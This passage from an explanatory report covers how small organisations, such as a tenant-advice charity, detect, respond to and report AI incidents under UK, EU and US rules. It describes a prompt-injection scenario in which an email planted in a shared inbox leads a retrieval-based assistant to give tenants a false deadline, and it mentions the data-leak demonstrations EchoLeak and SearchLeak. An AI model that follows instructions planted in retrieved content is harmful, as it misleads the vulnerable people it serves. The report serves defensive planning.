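- legal, regulatory and enforcement actions;
- financial, economic and market controls;
- avoidance and denial.

These additions account for about 40% of all the labels the researchers assigned. At least one of them appears in 77% to 81% of the classified entries, depending on the database. The 40% includes lawsuits, compensation and restrictions on the AI system as well as denials, so it isn't a rate of denial.

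Popchanovska and colleagues treat denial as a response that can prolong harm by delaying information that others need to act. The charity could unintentionally deny a real problem if the office manager couldn't reproduce a false date and told the tenant that she had misread the answer.

The study covers AI incidents of all kinds, but only those that reached the news. It records announced responses without checking whether anyone carried them out or they worked. One of its databases is the OECD's incident monitor, which later listed the SearchLeak demonstration as an actual theft. The study is useful as a catalogue of reactions, but a false date given to 20 tenants would probably not appear in it.

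### Whether a general security plan is enough

ISACA advises organisations to add AI to their existing security work. Its chief global strategy officer, Chris Dimitriadis, argues that "the tools to govern AI responsibly already exist" and includes incident response and recovery among them. This approach suits small organisations, which are more likely to maintain one plan than two.

IBM's findings give this view some support. About one in five organisations in its study had a security incident involving an AI model or application. The two most common types, at 27% each, were badly configured cloud services and compromised connections to other software, which a competent security team already knows how to deal with. Prompt injection was less common but caused an average loss of $5.89 million.

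Gekker and colleagues reach a different conclusion in their July 2026 research agenda. They accept that data leaks and privacy breaches fit established practice, but say that manipulated inputs, model theft and attacks on a model's integrity fall largely outside existing frameworks, with no clear ways to detect the problem, identify its source or repair it. They also describe current responses as fragmented and sometimes improvised.

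These recommendations come from expert analysis rather than tests of response plans. Some of the writers work for companies that sell AI security assessments or monitoring, and could benefit if others follow them. The writers disclose this, and the research organisation RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias.

A false closing date is a good test of the disagreement. Suppose the charity has a sound general plan, and a stranger's email to an inbox open to anyone leads the assistant to give tenants the wrong closing date for the council's hardship fund. Nobody stole a password or installed malware, and no data left the charity. Since none of the usual triggers for the plan has occurred, the adviser who takes the first call will probably record a complaint about bad advice.

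DSIT's survey has the same gap. Its questionnaire lists attacks such as ransomware, phishing and unauthorised access to files, but has no item for a manipulated AI answer. A charity that discovered the planted email might report it as phishing or under "any other types". IBM's study couldn't include this case because it covered only organisations that had suffered a data breach. Its evidence that familiar causes are common therefore doesn't apply to an attack that leaks no data.

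Much of the general plan works once someone starts it, but it probably lacks a way to trace the answer back to the email and to find the tenants who received that answer.

A general plan can therefore be enough if the charity adds these steps and a new trigger for using the plan, such as any answer that conflicts with an official source on a deadline, amount or phone number. One extra page would be more realistic for five people than a separate AI plan. Only adding the assistant to a list of important systems would not help, because the adviser would still have no reason to treat the call as a security incident.

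### When an operator has to report

The table compares two incidents at an advice service. In one, the assistant reveals a tenant's debts to a stranger. In the other, it gives tenants a false closing date but reveals no private information.

| Rule | Who reports | Leaked debts | False closing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK data protection law | The organisation responsible for the data | Yes, unless a risk to the tenant is unlikely | No |
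| Charity Commission guidance (England and Wales) | The charity's trustees | Yes, if serious | Possibly, if it causes significant harm |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Usually the provider of a high-risk system | Not for an ordinary advice assistant | Not for an ordinary advice assistant |
| US state breach laws | The organisation that holds the data | Depends on the state and the type of data | No |

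The UK's data protection law, the UK GDPR, defines a personal data breach as a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or destruction of personal data, or to unauthorised access or disclosure. An organisation must notify the Information Commissioner's Office within 72 hours of discovering a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. A leak like the one researchers demonstrated in EchoLeak would normally count as a breach if it exposed tenants' details. Giving tenants a false closing date for a fund doesn't count, even if 50 of them lose money because of it, because the date isn't personal data.

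The rule most likely to cover the false date is a general one on serious incidents. The Charity Commission expects trustees to report these promptly, including any that cause or risk significant harm to the people a charity helps. One late application that the council accepts would probably not count as serious. If a dozen tenants lost help with their rent, the trustees would have good reason to report it. In DSIT's survey, only 30% of charities had guidance on when to report an incident externally.

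**The EU AI Act.** The Act does not cover a British charity that advises only British tenants, but it could cover a similar service in Ireland. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk AI systems will have to report serious incidents to national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights. The link between the AI system and the harm can be indirect, as A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* notes, so a provider might still have to report harm that occurred because someone chose to follow bad advice.

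That test won't apply to most advice assistants because they aren't high-risk systems. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. An assistant that only explains the rules is probably not on the list, although a council's system for assessing benefit applications could be.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* postponed the main rules for the listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* includes access to essential services among the listed high-risk uses.

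The amendment does not postpone the reporting duty in Article 73 by name. Provisions without a later date have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. However, the amendment does postpone the rules that define a high-risk system, so the reporting duty probably has little practical effect before December 2027. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists the Commission's guidance on reporting as a draft.

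If an organisation using a high-risk system can't reach the provider, or gets no answer within 24 hours, the duty to report passes to that organisation, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. A charity that builds its own assistant on a no-code platform might itself count as the provider.

In the EU, organisations that provide or use AI, even an ordinary advice assistant, must take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, taking account of what staff already know and whom the system serves. The amended AI Act doesn't require a particular level of knowledge or mention prompt injection as a required topic, but an Irish charity could reasonably use staff training to explain that an email can change the assistant's answer.

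All 50 US states have data breach notification laws, but these cover unauthorised access to, or acquisition of, certain kinds of personal information, so a false date wouldn't trigger them. Two other US rules go beyond personal data but would rarely affect a small advice service. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires listed companies to disclose serious cybersecurity incidents within four business days of deciding that they are material to investors. Its definition of an incident includes damage to the integrity of information, which could cover a planted document, but the rule doesn't apply to charities, which have no investors. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. It doesn't require operators of advice assistants to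 report their errors.

These rules set a minimum. The charity has no legal deadline for reporting the false closing date to a data protection regulator, but tenants who rely on that date could miss the real deadline for applying to the fund.

### What operators learn from suppliers

Since June 2024, Microsoft has listed critical problems in its cloud services in the public catalogue of software flaws, even when customers don't need to act, so operators can look up EchoLeak and SearchLeak. An entry typically includes a description, a severity score and confirmation of the repair, but not whether anyone used the flaw against a particular customer or which past answers that customer should check.

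Disclosure can also come before the repair, as with Atlassian's Rovo, but it helps operators only if they read the announcement. In DSIT's survey, 9% of charities had formally reviewed the security risks from their immediate suppliers, and 31% had looked for outside information or guidance on cyber security. The charity's office manager is unlikely to follow a security company's blog, and she may not know which company's model her no-code platform uses.

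Under data protection law, a supplier that handles tenants' personal data for the charity must tell the charity about a personal data breach without undue delay. This duty doesn't cover a flaw that researchers found and nobody exploited, or a false date that affected no personal data.

The supplier may not issue a notice about a planted email. The retriever found a relevant passage and the model answered from it, so the software worked as designed and there may be no flaw to catalogue. The charity could ask the supplier to message it directly if the supplier finds the same email in other customers' corpora, and whenever it repairs a flaw that could have affected answers. The message would need to include the dates when the assistant was exposed, so that the office manager could check the answers from that period.
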